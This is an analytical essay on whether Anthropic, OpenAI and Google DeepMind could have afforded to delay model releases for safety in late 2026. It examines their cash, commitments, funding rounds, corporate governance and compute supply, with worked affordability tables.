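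Anthropic's committed payments are the $70.7 billion in its schedule plus $20 billion for payroll and other costs. The $20 billion is based on second-quarter spending of $10.6 billion, of which $5.6 billion went to computing. For OpenAI, the last column includes all $95 billion of expected spending as committed, which is a worst case.

| Twelve months from September 30, 2026, in billions of dollars | Anthropic, commitments ignored | Anthropic, commitments counted | OpenAI, commitments ignored | OpenAI, all spending counted as committed |
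|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid funds | 132 | 132 | 45 | 45 |
| Expected receipts | 68 | 68 | 40 | 40 |
| Committed payments | 0 | −91 | 0 | −95 |
| Minimum reserve | −23 | −23 | −24 | −24 |
| **Usable slack** | **177** | **86** | **61** | **−34** |
| Cost of delay | 10 | 10 | 6 | 6 |
| **Could the lab afford it?** | **Yes, with 167 to spare** | **Yes, with 76 to spare** | **Yes, with 55 to spare** | **No, it is 40 short** |

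The test is slightly too strict in one respect, because the cost of delay includes the loss of extra sales from the new model, but the receipts in the table do not include those sales.

Anthropic could afford a three-month delay even if it lost half of its existing revenue instead of a tenth. The delay would then cost $37 billion and leave Anthropic with $49 billion to spare. Losing that much revenue seems unlikely, since many customers would have to rebuild software around a rival's model to switch.

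The assumption about receipts is probably the weakest. The affordability test is meant to count only assured receipts, but Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, stresses that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time. About 79 percent of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from services that customers pay for as they use them. Even with no receipts for a year, though, Anthropic could have made its committed payments, kept its reserve and had about $18 billion left.

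OpenAI's result depends on how much of its spending is actually committed. It could have afforded the delay without new money if no more than $55 billion of the $95 billion was committed and it was willing to cut the rest. That would cut its planned spending by about two-fifths and probably disrupt its research and products. Its leaders might call that impossible, but under the rule Benczkowski set for companies that tell prosecutors they cannot pay, lost growth would generally not count as inability to pay.

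The delay is also a small part of OpenAI's shortfall. In the worst case, the lab is $34 billion short without the delay, and the delay adds $6 billion. OpenAI would have to cut spending or find new money either way. Closing the $20 billion round that it was reportedly struggling to complete would still leave it $14 billion short without the delay, or $20 billion short with it. Its leaders might reasonably fear that a delay would scare off the investors they already needed. If investors withheld $20 billion because of a missed release, the delay would have cost $26 billion.

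### Looking further ahead

A twelve-month test makes Anthropic's finances look stronger than they are, because its payments rise steeply afterward. Williams argues that Anthropic needs annual revenue of hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its spending, and that the company could struggle to pay if growth slows. Leaders who thought a delay would damage growth for years might therefore feel constrained even with $132 billion available.

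If revenue stayed at its third-quarter level and costs other than the commitments stayed at $20 billion a year, Anthropic would receive about $288 billion and pay out about $537 billion from October 2026 to the end of 2030. The gap of about $249 billion is almost exactly what Anthropic had after the public offering, so its money would last until the end of 2030. Without the offering, it would have run out in the spring of 2029.

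If Anthropic's revenue did not grow and a three-month delay permanently drove away customers who provide a tenth of it, the total loss by the end of 2030 would be about $32 billion, leaving the company about $31 billion short. Zero growth is a pessimistic assumption for a company whose revenue rose 47 percent in a single quarter, and Anthropic would have four years to cut costs, renegotiate contracts or use its rights to end some of them. Still, the projection is not a worst case, because it leaves out the deals without a fixed price and any growth in payroll.

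Looking further ahead makes a fear of losing customers more reasonable, but it does not show that Anthropic had to release a model in the autumn of 2026. The shortage is years away and depends on events that Anthropic's leaders could respond to.

### Commitments that limit a lab but were its own choice

Contracts can make a lab's claim of necessity true even when it has a large bank balance, as with the invented lab in the affordability test, but the lab's own leaders signed those contracts. Suppose a lab has $30 billion of usable slack in March and signs a contract that will cost $28 billion over the next year. It cannot afford a $6 billion delay in September, although it could have signed for $20 billion in March and kept enough money for one.

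One can judge such a case by running the affordability test for both dates. The September test shows whether the lab could still wait, and the March test shows whether it could have kept that option and at what cost. If the lab already had no slack in March, perhaps because a supplier would sell only a huge contract, the claim of necessity is stronger. Leaders also bear less responsibility if they could not have foreseen the squeeze, for example because revenue suddenly halved.

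Anthropic's leaders foresaw this kind of squeeze, and EconoTimes reports that Amodei discussed it at the DealBook Summit in December 2025. A lab must reserve chips and data centers years in advance, when it can only guess at its future sales. It could lose customers to competitors if it buys too little, or be unable to pay if it buys too much. Amodei said that Anthropic therefore planned around a low-growth scenario near the 10th percentile, which it expected to beat about nine times out of ten.

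This makes it hard for Anthropic to blame its contracts for a hurried release. In the example above, a three-month delay costs about 15 percent of a year's revenue, and a company that plans for unusually weak sales should be able to survive that loss. Anthropic may have become less cautious since Amodei spoke, as its total of $900.9 billion includes contracts signed after September 2026. But signing more contracts while preparing to sell shares would have been a choice.

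Anthropic owes the same amount for its reserved computing capacity whether or not it releases a model, so delaying a release does not increase these payments. The payments do reduce the cash available to cover lost sales, but during a delay the lab could use some of the capacity for the safety tests that were the reason to wait.

Anthropic's case against slowing down unilaterally seems to rest more on competition than on cash. Mowshowitz reads the S-1 as committing the company to some outside evaluation of its models, while making other steps to slow the frontier depend on the whole industry. Mowshowitz also reports that Anthropic expects to lose to rivals if it does not use AI to speed up its AI research. Large cash reserves do not refute that argument, because Anthropic might not be able to regain a lost lead by spending more.

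Contract dates matter more for OpenAI, because counting commitments changes its result. In March 2026 it had $73 billion and was burning less than $4 billion a quarter. If it signed most of its 2027 contracts around then, its leaders gave up the ability to wait when they had plenty of money. If it signed them earlier, when it had less cash and depended on a few suppliers, the claim that it had little choice would be easier to believe.

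## Google DeepMind and the problem of a lab inside a rich parent

Nobody outside Google can apply the affordability test to Google DeepMind itself, because the lab holds no funding rounds, has no cash runway of its own and publishes no full accounts. Its money comes from Alphabet, Google's parent company, which could almost certainly have afforded to delay a model for three months in the autumn of 2026. There is much less public evidence about whether the lab's own leaders could have ordered a delay.

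### Alphabet's finances

Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026), a quarterly report to American regulators, lists $242.5 billion in cash and marketable securities at the end of June 2026, almost twice as much as six months earlier. That total probably overstates what Alphabet could spend quickly. Its marketable securities rose by about $90 billion in those six months, but net purchases account for only about $10 billion of the rise. Most of the other $80 billion is probably its stake in the rocket company SpaceX, since Alphabet attributes most of its second-quarter gains on shares to SpaceX and an unnamed private company. A stake that large is hard to sell quickly without lowering the price. Excluding the $80 billion, Alphabet had about $162 billion.

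Alphabet is also spending more cash than its businesses generate. Rijo (2026), in *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*, reports that operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, while purchases of property and equipment, mostly for AI, cost $51.4 billion. Free cash flow, defined here as operating cash flow minus capital spending, was therefore negative $9.1 billion, the second negative quarter in a row. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from new notes and $12.4 billion from new shares that quarter. To meet its plan for 2026, it would have to spend another $63 billion to $73 billion on property and equipment by the end of December.

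Its commitments are larger still. Rijo (2026), in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3*, takes three figures from Alphabet's third-quarter filing:

- $924.4 billion of purchase commitments
- $130.5 billion of data center and energy leases that have not yet started
- $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and power equipment, which Alphabet pays only if those companies or their tenants do not

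The first figure alone is slightly more than Anthropic's total of $900.9 billion. But Alphabet's quarterly revenue was $127.6 billion, more than seven times Anthropic's, and its customers had signed contracts worth another $567.7 billion in future revenue.

### Could Alphabet afford a delay?

Suppose Alphabet had held back a new Gemini model for three months from the end of September 2026. In the earlier estimate for Anthropic and OpenAI, such a delay cost 0.6 times quarterly revenue. Alphabet does not publish Gemini's revenue, so the closest substitute is Google Cloud's, which was $30.7 billion in the third quarter. On that basis, the delay would have cost about $18 billion.

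This is probably too high for Cloud, which also sells office software and computing that do not depend on the newest Gemini model. Google also rents chips to rival labs, so it would still earn money indirectly from some customers who left. But the estimate leaves out any users who would abandon Google Search for a better chatbot.

The calculation below starts from the $162 billion and uses operating cash flow for the past twelve months. Payments to shareholders and for staff share awards continue at the pace of early 2026. The $30 billion reserve is a judgment, roughly equal to the cash, excluding securities, that Alphabet held at the end of 2025. In the first column, Alphabet spends $68 billion on property and equipment every quarter, the middle of the range for late 2026. In the second, this spending stays at the third-quarter level.

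| Twelve months from September 30, 2026, in billions of dollars | Capital spending at the planned pace | Capital spending held at the third-quarter level |
|---|---|---|
| Liquid funds, without the probable SpaceX stake | 162 | 162 |
| Operating cash flow | 180 | 180 |
| Capital spending | −272 | −205 |
| Dividends and staff share awards | −35 | −35 |
| Minimum reserve | −30 | −30 |
| **Usable slack** | **5** | **72** |
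| Cost of delay | 18 | 18 |
| **Could Alphabet afford it?** | **No, it is 13 short** | **Yes, with 54 to spare** |

Even Alphabet, one of the world's richest companies, fails the test if all its planned building counts as committed. But its $13 billion shortfall is only about 5 percent of a year's capital spending, whereas OpenAI, in its worst case, would have had to cut its total spending by about two-fifths. Alphabet could have covered the shortfall with less than half of what it borrowed in the third quarter, or by selling some securities. Its filings do not show how much of the planned building it could postpone without breaking a contract, but it would need to postpone very little.

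Investors are a more plausible source of pressure than a shortage of cash. Huamani (2026), in *Google misses Wall Street expectations, Alphabet stock sinks in early after-hours trading*, reports that the shares fell more than 10 percent after the third-quarter results, although revenue had grown by 25 percent. Alphabet's leaders could reasonably fear a similar reaction to a late Gemini model. But a lower share price takes no cash out of the company, and ordinary shareholders would struggle to remove its leaders because Google's founders own most of the Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Based on the share counts in the June filing, Class B shares have almost 59 percent of the votes.

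### What the accounts reveal about the lab

Alphabet reports results for three segments: Google Services (which includes Search and YouTube), Google Cloud, and Other Bets (a group of smaller businesses). Google DeepMind is not one of them. Alphabet puts the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities", along with philanthropy, some fines and part of its finance, legal and personnel costs.

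These activities lost $5.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026, up from $3.4 billion a year earlier. The loss is a rough upper limit on what Alphabet recorded there for general model development. The lab's full cost could be higher, because Alphabet may charge other AI work to its segments and records the cost of the chips it buys as an expense only gradually.

Alphabet counts subscriptions that include the best Gemini models toward Google Services, and sales of Gemini to businesses toward Google Cloud. Delaying a model would therefore reduce the reported results of segments that do not build it. Alphabet states that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, uses each segment's operating income to allocate resources among the segments, so their heads have a reason to want the next model on time, regardless of what the lab's researchers think.

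Part of the lab, a British company called DeepMind Technologies Limited, publishes accounts. It carries out research for the rest of Alphabet. Its latest available *Directors' Report and Financial Statements*, for 2024, reports revenue of £1.325 billion, all from other Alphabet companies, and a profit of £174 million. That profit is poor evidence of slack because much of it comes from a margin the company adds to the fees it charges within the group, under an internal pricing rule that Alphabet could change.

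The usual ratio for unabsorbed slack would be especially misleading here. The British company had £686 million in current assets and £131 million in debts due within a year, so its current ratio was 5.2, which looks very comfortable. But the current assets were all money owed to it, presumably mostly by other Alphabet companies, and its balance sheet shows no cash. Its directors justified treating it as a going concern by pointing to a written promise of support from Google. In 2023 it had paid its parent a £175 million dividend, more than that year's profit.

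Most of the lab's resources do not appear in these accounts. Other Alphabet companies employ the staff and charge the British company for them. FutureSearch, a forecasting firm, puts those charges at £1.01 billion in 2024, about nine-tenths of the British company's administrative costs. DeepMind (2026) reported to the British government that it paid its suppliers only about £15 million in the first half of 2026, so someone else must be paying for nearly all the chips.

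### How a head office divides money

Economists call the movement of money between the divisions of one company an internal capital market. In *Internal Capital Markets and the Competition for Corporate Resources* (1997), Jeremy Stein modeled a head office that cannot raise enough money for every good project. Each division's manager wants a bigger budget, and the head office has the authority to move cash from one division to another, which Stein called "winner-picking".

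A division's income may not show how much it is free to spend, because the head office can move money between divisions. Suppose an advertising division earns $10 billion and could invest it in a project that returns $12 billion. An AI division has earned nothing, but it has a project that also costs $10 billion and returns $15 billion. If the head office gives the money to the AI division, the advertising division has to abandon a profitable project even though it earned the cash.

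The model implies that a lab inside a parent company could lose funding if it delays a product. The parent weighs the lab against other uses of the same money, and a delay may make the lab look like a worse investment. DeepMind's leaders might fear losing chips or staff in the next annual plan, much as OpenAI's leaders might fear losing investors.

In *Cash Flow and Investment: Evidence from Internal Capital Markets* (1997), Owen Lamont tested whether trouble in one division of a company spreads to others. The price of oil fell by about half in 1986. Lamont examined 40 non-oil divisions of 26 companies that had earned at least a quarter of their cash flow from oil. He excluded businesses such as petrochemicals, whose own prospects depended on the oil price, and compared the remaining divisions' investment with the median in their industries.

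When oil became cheaper, the oil companies cut investment in their non-oil divisions significantly compared with the rest of those divisions' industries. This should not have happened if each division's budget depended only on its own prospects. The cuts were concentrated in divisions that the rest of the company had subsidized in 1985. The sample is small and covers a single shock, and the cuts may partly have ended the kind of wasteful spending Jensen described in the oil industry. Either way, a division could lose funding because of events in another part of the company.

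DeepMind resembles the subsidized divisions because it is funded by advertising and cloud computing. A fall in advertising could shrink its budget even if Gemini were doing well. But so far Alphabet has been moving money toward AI. It spent $28.3 billion buying back its own shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026. In June 2026 it raised $49.6 billion by selling new shares, partly to pay for AI infrastructure. A claim that Alphabet was too short of money to fund the lab would be hard to believe in 2026, but Alphabet could still give the lab plenty of chips without giving it the authority to slow down.

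### Who can order a delay, and who can refuse a contract

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive. Hassabis can presumably tell researchers to keep testing a model, but keeping a finished model out of Google's products would affect divisions he does not run. In June 2025 Pichai gave Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, a second post as Google's chief AI architect, to get the lab's models into products faster. The appointment tied the lab's schedule more closely to the rest of the company.

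Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, in its February 2025 version, offers some evidence about releases. It names two DeepMind councils and one Google council that may review and approve the response when a model reaches an early-warning threshold for a dangerous ability. DeepMind's leaders therefore have a formal part in decisions about the most dangerous models. The framework does not settle what happens if the lab wants to wait and Pichai wants to release, and these reviews do not cover commercial launches of models that reach no threshold.

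The British company's directors are even less likely to make the decisions. In 2024 they were Kenneth Yi and Valentine Bohan, not Hassabis. DeepMind's *Directors' Duties under section 172 of the Companies Act* says the directors delegate daily operating decisions to management. Management reports to the Alphabet board on business relationships and research collaborations, and the directors receive the same information.

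Large contracts seem to be further from the lab's control than releases. Google Cloud sells Gemini to businesses and governments, and the British research company has no outside customers it could refuse. It was Alphabet's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, who told investors in October 2026 that capital spending would "increase significantly" in 2027, as Huamani reports. Google and the lab at least partly share policy on which customers are acceptable. When Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons in February 2025, Hassabis announced the change with James Manyika, a Google senior vice president.

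*The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that DeepMind's leaders had spent years negotiating for a separate legal structure to gain more independence, and had failed. This suggests that they thought their authority was too limited and that Google was able to keep it that way. It does not show that Google has ever overruled them on a particular release.

Alphabet's wealth is very weak evidence against a claim that Hassabis had to release a model, because Alphabet would be equally rich whether or not he had the power to delay it. A past request by the lab for more time would be better evidence, whether it was granted or refused.

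### When the split matters to outsiders

People harmed by a Gemini model have little reason to care which office approved it. They could fairly say that Alphabet chose how to divide itself and should not benefit from that choice. Otherwise any rich company could put its safety staff in a unit with no money and then use the unit's lack of money as an excuse.

Alphabet's resources are the right measure of slack when judging the company. In August 2025, British lawmakers accused Google DeepMind of a "breach of trust" over a late safety report for Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to a headline on Fortune's *Google DeepMind* page. In the first half of that year, Alphabet's operations generated $24 billion more than it spent on property and equipment, and it spent even more than that buying its own shares. A safety report would have cost a tiny fraction of either sum, so Alphabet could not have blamed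 a lack of funds, even if the lab's own budget had been tight.

The split does matter when outsiders judge a person or try to change a decision. If Pichai set a release date over Hassabis's objections, Hassabis might honestly say that the lab's leaders had no choice short of resigning, but Pichai could not. A campaign to persuade DeepMind's leaders to wait would then target people who already agreed. But if Hassabis had the authority to delay and never used it, Alphabet's wealth would count against him too.

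## Oversubscribed funding rounds as a sign of bargaining power

OpenAI and Anthropic, unlike Google DeepMind, have to persuade outside investors to fund them, and at times investors have wanted far more shares than the labs were selling. This excess demand is good evidence that a lab could have turned away any one ordinary investor, but weaker evidence that it could have slowed down, because most of those investors expect growth in return for their money.

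### How a share sale works

In a typical private round, a lead investor and the company agree on a price, other investors ask for shares at that price, and the company decides how many each of them gets. In a stock market listing, the company and its banks publish a price range and collect non-binding orders. Once the order book closes, they set the final price and divide up the shares.

A sale is oversubscribed if investors ask for more than is on offer:

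**subscription multiple = value of orders at the offer price ÷ value of shares on offer**

"Five times oversubscribed" usually means that investors ordered five times the amount on offer, although read literally it could mean six times. The multiple is based on the total value of orders, not the number of investors, so one fund ordering $10 billion of shares counts as much as a thousand funds ordering $10 million each.

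Excess demand gives a lab bargaining power because the lab can replace one investor with another. Suppose a lab is selling $10 billion of shares and investors want $25 billion. If a contested fund accounts for $4 billion of that demand, the others still want $21 billion, so the lab can refuse the fund and still raise the full $10 billion. It can also refuse a condition, such as a seat on its board, if enough of the others will invest without one. Refusing a deadline is riskier, since the other investors may have lost interest by the time the lab is ready.

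### OpenAI in August 2025

In August 2025 OpenAI raised $8.3 billion at a valuation of $300 billion. *OpenAI's latest funding round was so popular early investors were reportedly miffed* (Smith, 2025) cites a *New York Times* report that the round was five times oversubscribed, which implies that investors asked for about $41.5 billion. The investment firm Dragoneer led the round with $2.8 billion. If Dragoneer asked for no more than it received, the other investors asked for about $38.7 billion. Even if they really wanted only a quarter of that, OpenAI could have refused Dragoneer and still filled the round.

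OpenAI turned away money from some early investors to make room for new ones, which reportedly frustrated them. The plan it announced in March also gave it until the end of the year to raise the money. If OpenAI had claimed in August that it had to accept one fund's terms, the claim would have been hard to believe.

But some of the August investors probably ordered shares because they were cheap, and would have ordered fewer at a higher price. OpenAI sold the shares at its March valuation, although its annual recurring revenue had risen from $10 billion in June to more than $13 billion. In October, existing shareholders sold shares at a valuation of $500 billion, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's up to $110 billion raise* (2026). On paper, the August investors had gained two-thirds in about two months.

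### Why orders overstate demand

Investors often ask for more shares than they want. Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO Drew Nearly $500 Billion in Orders*, explains that fund managers pad their orders because they expect the seller to cut them back. If every investor orders just enough to end up with the amount it wants, then

**real multiple = reported multiple × share of each order that investors expect to receive**

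Suppose a round is five times oversubscribed, and investors have inflated their orders because they expect to receive only half of what they request. Real demand is then 2.5 times the amount on offer, so the lab can still choose among investors. If they expect to receive only a fifth, real demand just matches the amount on offer, and the lab would struggle to replace even one investor.

Sellers also benefit from reports of high demand. In *Anthropic and the IPO Oversubscription Myth*, Kedrosky (2026) calls oversubscription largely a marketing statistic, because the banks choose the size of the offering, help set its price, collect the orders and then leak the total. Kedrosky once ordered all of Facebook's offering, knowing the order was not binding.

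Leaking an oversubscription figure can even increase oversubscription. The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO is about six times oversubscribed, say sources* (2026) appeared several days before Anthropic's order book closed, so an investor who read it had a reason to order six times as many shares as it wanted to receive. Some investors were also offering parts of their allocations to other buyers for a fee, so not every order came from someone who wanted to own the shares.

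Kedrosky adds that listings only happen if they are oversubscribed. If that is roughly true, a company that badly needs to list will look oversubscribed about as often as one that could easily wait. The likelihood ratio for oversubscription alone is then close to 1, though a very high multiple may still be some evidence of bargaining power.

Low prices also cause excess demand, and Kevin Rock's 1986 model gives one reason sellers accept them. In the model, some investors know more than others. Suppose two companies each sell shares at $100, but one company's shares are worth $120 and the other's $80. Well-informed investors order only the better shares. A fund that can't tell the difference orders five of each, and might get one of the better shares and all five of the worse ones. It would then gain $20 and lose $100. Funds like this will stop ordering unless companies generally charge less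 than their shares are worth.

Lawrence Benveniste and Paul Spindt offered another reason in 1989. Banks need investors to reveal how much they would pay, and they reward the ones who do by selling them cheap shares. Strong demand therefore raises the final price, but only part of the way to what investors would pay.

Kedrosky cites a 2008 paper on 256 Hong Kong listings from 1993 to 1997 whose findings fit this pattern. Shares in the most heavily subscribed listings rose by an average of 60 percent on their first day, while those in the least subscribed fell by 6.7 percent. But over twelve months of later trading, the most heavily subscribed shares lost 11.3 percent and the least subscribed gained 24.8 percent. A lab that can choose among investors in the week of its listing may therefore be unable to do so a year later.

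### Anthropic's listing in November 2026

Anthropic and its co-founders first offered 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. Ehsan reports orders of nearly $500 billion, about $400 billion of it from institutions and most of the rest from individuals. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO Draws $10 Billion-Plus Orders, Pricing at Top of Range* (2026) reports that several single orders were for $10 billion or more. Krudy's *Anthropic IPO prices above expectations, markets steady ahead of debut* (2026) reports that Anthropic then enlarged the offering to 980 million shares and priced it at $83. The banks also took up an option on another 147 million shares, which brought the total to $93.5 billion.

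The oversubscription multiple depends on which offering size the orders are compared with. The orders were almost eight times the original offering at the top of its range, about six times the enlarged offering, and just over five times the final total.

Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, and only that part could add to its slack. The seven co-founders received the other $1.96 billion, or about $280 million each, by selling 23.6 million of their own shares. The distinction matters more when existing shareholders sell most of the shares. In OpenAI's October 2025 sale, they sold all of them, so the sale showed that investors were keen but gave the company no new money to spend.

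Ehsan considers the larger offering and higher price better evidence of demand than the orders, because banks usually increase both only when they expect demand to last beyond the first trade. But a price range is easier to beat if the company sets it low. The Straits Times notes that some companies do this deliberately, and that Anthropic's initial target was below what some investors had expected.

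The trading price after the sale is more convincing evidence. *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation* (Bhuiyan, 2026) reports a closing price of $97, 17 percent more than the $83 Anthropic had charged. The banks' use of their option to buy extra shares is also informative, because they could have bought those shares for less on the market if the price had fallen below $83.

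At $97 a share, Anthropic would have raised another $15.4 billion. It might not have been able to charge that much, because only some of the shares change hands on the first day and, if Benveniste and Spindt are right, investors expect a discount. Still, Anthropic clearly had room to be selective. It could have rejected one $10 billion order and still sold every share, as long as the remaining investors really wanted about a fifth of what they had ordered.

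Anthropic also refused to give investors a say in how the company is run, which many investors want. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei can't always have his way* (Olson, 2026) reports that the founders were to keep 50.1 percent of the votes and that a trust set up to protect the company's safety mission chooses most of the directors. In the prospectus, Anthropic also asked buyers not to think of their purchase "in purely transactional terms", according to *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (Dina, 2026). Investors still ordered far more shares than were on offer. This is direct evidence that Anthropic could refuse a condition, since it did so and still sold the shares.

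Anthropic's leaders also seem to have had a choice about timing. Olson criticizes Amodei for insisting on a listing before Thanksgiving while technology shares were falling. Over the summer, investors had expected a valuation of $2 trillion, but the final price valued the company at about $1.49 trillion, counting shares it had promised but not yet issued. Anthropic had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, so it could have waited for a better market. Its leaders may have feared the market would get worse, which is a good reason to sell early but does not mean they had to.

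### Promised money and investors who are also suppliers

A large round can also make a lab look freer than it is if much of the money has yet to arrive. In March 2026 OpenAI announced a $122 billion round, the largest private round in history, at a valuation of $852 billion. OpenAI (2026) described the money as "committed capital". Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese technology investor SoftBank accounted for 90 percent of it.

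| Investor | Billions of dollars | Condition or other tie to OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, initial investment | 15 | Sells OpenAI cloud computing |
| Amazon, later investment | 35 | Depends on a listing or a technological milestone |
| Nvidia | 30 | Sells the chips OpenAI mainly uses |
| SoftBank | 30 | Works with OpenAI on data centers |
| Microsoft, investment funds and individuals | 12 | Microsoft also sells OpenAI cloud computing |

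Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Valued at $852 Billion After Mega $122 Billion Round* (2026) reports a condition on Amazon's $35 billion. The Decoder, citing The Information, identifies that condition as reaching "AGI" (artificial general intelligence), roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work. OpenAI mentioned only "certain conditions".

At most $87 billion of the round was therefore free of this condition. The affordability test should not count the other $35 billion as assured until OpenAI meets the condition. The condition also makes waiting more expensive. OpenAI plans to list in 2027, according to Deutscher (2026), in *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*. If a long safety delay pushed the listing back a year, Amazon's $35 billion could arrive a year later too. That is far more than the estimated $6 billion in sales that OpenAI would lose in a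 three-month delay, although OpenAI would still receive the $35 billion eventually.

OpenAI agreed to this condition, so its leaders bear some responsibility for the pressure it creates. How much responsibility they bear depends on whether they could have raised the money without it. They could easily have done without most of the smaller investors, since more than two dozen of them shared $12 billion, but Amazon would have been much harder to replace.

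One reason is that Amazon was also selling computing power to OpenAI. When Amazon agreed to invest, the two companies extended an existing $38 billion cloud contract by $100 billion over eight years. Spread evenly, the extension comes to $12.5 billion a year, so Amazon's first $15 billion would cover little more than fourteen months of it. The Decoder calls the arrangement circular, because Amazon and Nvidia both benefit when OpenAI uses the money it raises to buy their products. An investor that expects purchases in return may pay more for shares than one that expects only profits. If OpenAI had rejected Amazon's money, it might have lost the computing power as well.

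Even a record round may not increase a lab's slack if its expected cash needs grow by as much. OpenAI had recently raised its forecast of total cash burn through 2030 by about $111 billion, to $665 billion. The new money roughly matched that increase.

Suppliers invested in Anthropic too. Alongside its listing, Anthropic sold $26 billion of shares to seven companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and the chipmaker TSMC, at the public offering price of $83 a share. The Straits Times reports that Nvidia agreed to buy about $10 billion of these shares, and that Anthropic has committed tens of billions of dollars to deals for Nvidia's chips. Anthropic probably didn't need the suppliers' money, since orders for the public offering were about four times the value of both sales combined. It may have wanted closer ties with companies whose chips it needs, or those companies may have been powerful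 enough to ask for shares. In either case, their purchases are poor evidence of what an ordinary investor would pay.

### What investors would do if a lab slowed down

The argument so far assumes that a lab keeps growing after it refuses an investor. When investors want five times the shares on offer, they expect the company to grow very fast. If the lab announced a long pause, many of them might lose interest. On this view, a lab would lose its potential slack if it used that slack to slow down.

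OpenAI's experience in the autumn of 2026 partly supports this objection. In September it began raising $30 billion at an intended valuation of $1.4 trillion or more, according to *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk* (Faisal, 2026). That month it told investors that its annualized revenue would be $50 billion, nearly $20 billion less than it had told them in August, Landymore reports. It later reduced its target to at most $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. Some investors cut their allocations when the deadline came, according to *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion* (2026). By early November OpenAI had received $11 billion. A financial adviser described "lots of arm twisting" of existing investors, about fifteen months after OpenAI had been turning investors away.

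New models seem to affect the growth investors want. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described a slowdown in the first half of 2026, and that growth picked up after the company released GPT-5.6 Sol in June. Holding that model back for six months might have made the autumn round even harder to fill.

Besides slower growth, however, investors complained about OpenAI's spending and the opacity of its finances, and AI shares were falling. Investors still paid $11 billion at a valuation 47 percent higher than in March.

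OpenAI's bargaining power shrank. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue led the autumn round, according to *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026). Refusing the Emirati money would probably have left the round short, whereas if OpenAI had refused Dragoneer in 2025, investors who had not been able to invest as much as they wanted could have replaced its money.

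A lab that slows down can still try to raise money by accepting a lower price. At a valuation of $1.25 trillion, $20 billion buys 1.6 percent of the company. If a pause halved the valuation, the same money would buy 3.2 percent. The existing owners would dislike giving up the extra 1.6 percent, but they could survive it. The objection is therefore decisive only if investors would refuse to buy at any reasonable price.

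Investors are more likely to all stay away from a lab that is burning cash quickly. Each depends on others to pay for next year's losses, so each may hold back because it expects the rest to do so. OpenAI was more exposed to this danger in late 2026 than Anthropic, whose operations were generating cash.

Money that a lab has already received for its shares is much safer than money it hopes to raise. Shareholders who dislike a pause can sell their shares, but they generally cannot get their money back from the company. Anthropic would have kept the almost $250 billion it had after the listing even if its share price had halved the next week. That is enough to fund a pause of a few months, though perhaps not a permanent slowdown, given the payments it owes through 2030. OpenAI could also keep the $11 billion it received in November, but it could not count on Amazon's $35 billion.

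Anthropic's public shareholders also lack the votes to force its leaders to release a model. The founders' 50.1 percent outweighs all other shareholders combined, and the trust rather than the public chooses most directors. If Amodei held back a model and the shares fell, shareholders could complain or sell, but could not replace him themselves. Anthropic would have a weak case for saying that its shareholders had left it no choice.

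But voting control does not protect a lab from every effect of a falling share price. Employees who own shares would lose money too, and some might leave for a rival. The founders also cannot make anyone buy new shares, so their control is most useful while Anthropic has enough cash to operate without selling more.

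## Spare and scarce computing capacity

Anthropic held $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026 and was still short of chips. Investors can send a lab money in a day, but turning that money into working data centers takes months or years. A lab's claim that it had no choice may therefore be true because it lacked chips, even if it had plenty of cash.

### How compute differs from cash

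Even a lab with plenty of cash can buy only a limited amount of compute at short notice, because other customers have already reserved much of it. Anthropic described the market as "intensely competitive" in its prospectus, Forlini reports, and it bids against some of the richest companies in the world. The largest cloud companies expected to spend nearly $700 billion in 2026, and even that would not meet demand, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). Two researchers at Epoch AI, which tracks the industry, made a rough comparison of supply and demand for tokens, the small chunks of text that models read and write. They estimate in *The Epoch Brief* (2026) that the world's capacity to produce tokens is growing three- to fourfold a year while demand grows about tenfold.

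Despite the shortage, a lab with enough money can get more compute by outbidding some users outside frontier AI, though it may have to pay a lot more and wait for their contracts to end. Most AI compute probably goes to these other uses, as Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* points out. The group's later figures imply that the five largest American labs used roughly 30 percent of the world's total at the end of 2025.

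Compute also loses value quickly. Unspent cash can be used later, but an hour of idle chip time is lost, and chips lose value as faster ones arrive. The price of a one-year rental of Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to just over $2 during 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Labs therefore have little reason to keep a large reserve of idle chips the way they might keep cash, so a lab whose chips are all busy may still have slack.

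That slack is in the work the chips are doing. A lab can move many of its chips between training, experiments, safety work and serving users, often faster than it could retrain staff. For a given purpose, such as testing a new model, the relevant quantity is

**compute a lab can free = idle chips + chips on work that can wait + chips it can rent in time**

These correspond to unabsorbed, absorbed and potential slack. However, there are limits to moving work between chips. Anthropic told investors that the software that assigns its work to different makes of chip took years of investment to build. Epoch AI notes that when a cloud company runs a lab's models for its own customers, the lab may be unable to switch those chips to research.

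### What outsiders can observe

Labs do not publish how many chips they have idle or what each chip is doing. Outsiders have to rely on indirect signs.

| Indicator | How to read it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite images and power estimates | A finished data center's power supply limits how many chips can run there | Some of the chips may serve another company |
| Chip purchases | Large orders mean that more capacity is coming | Chips can take months to install |
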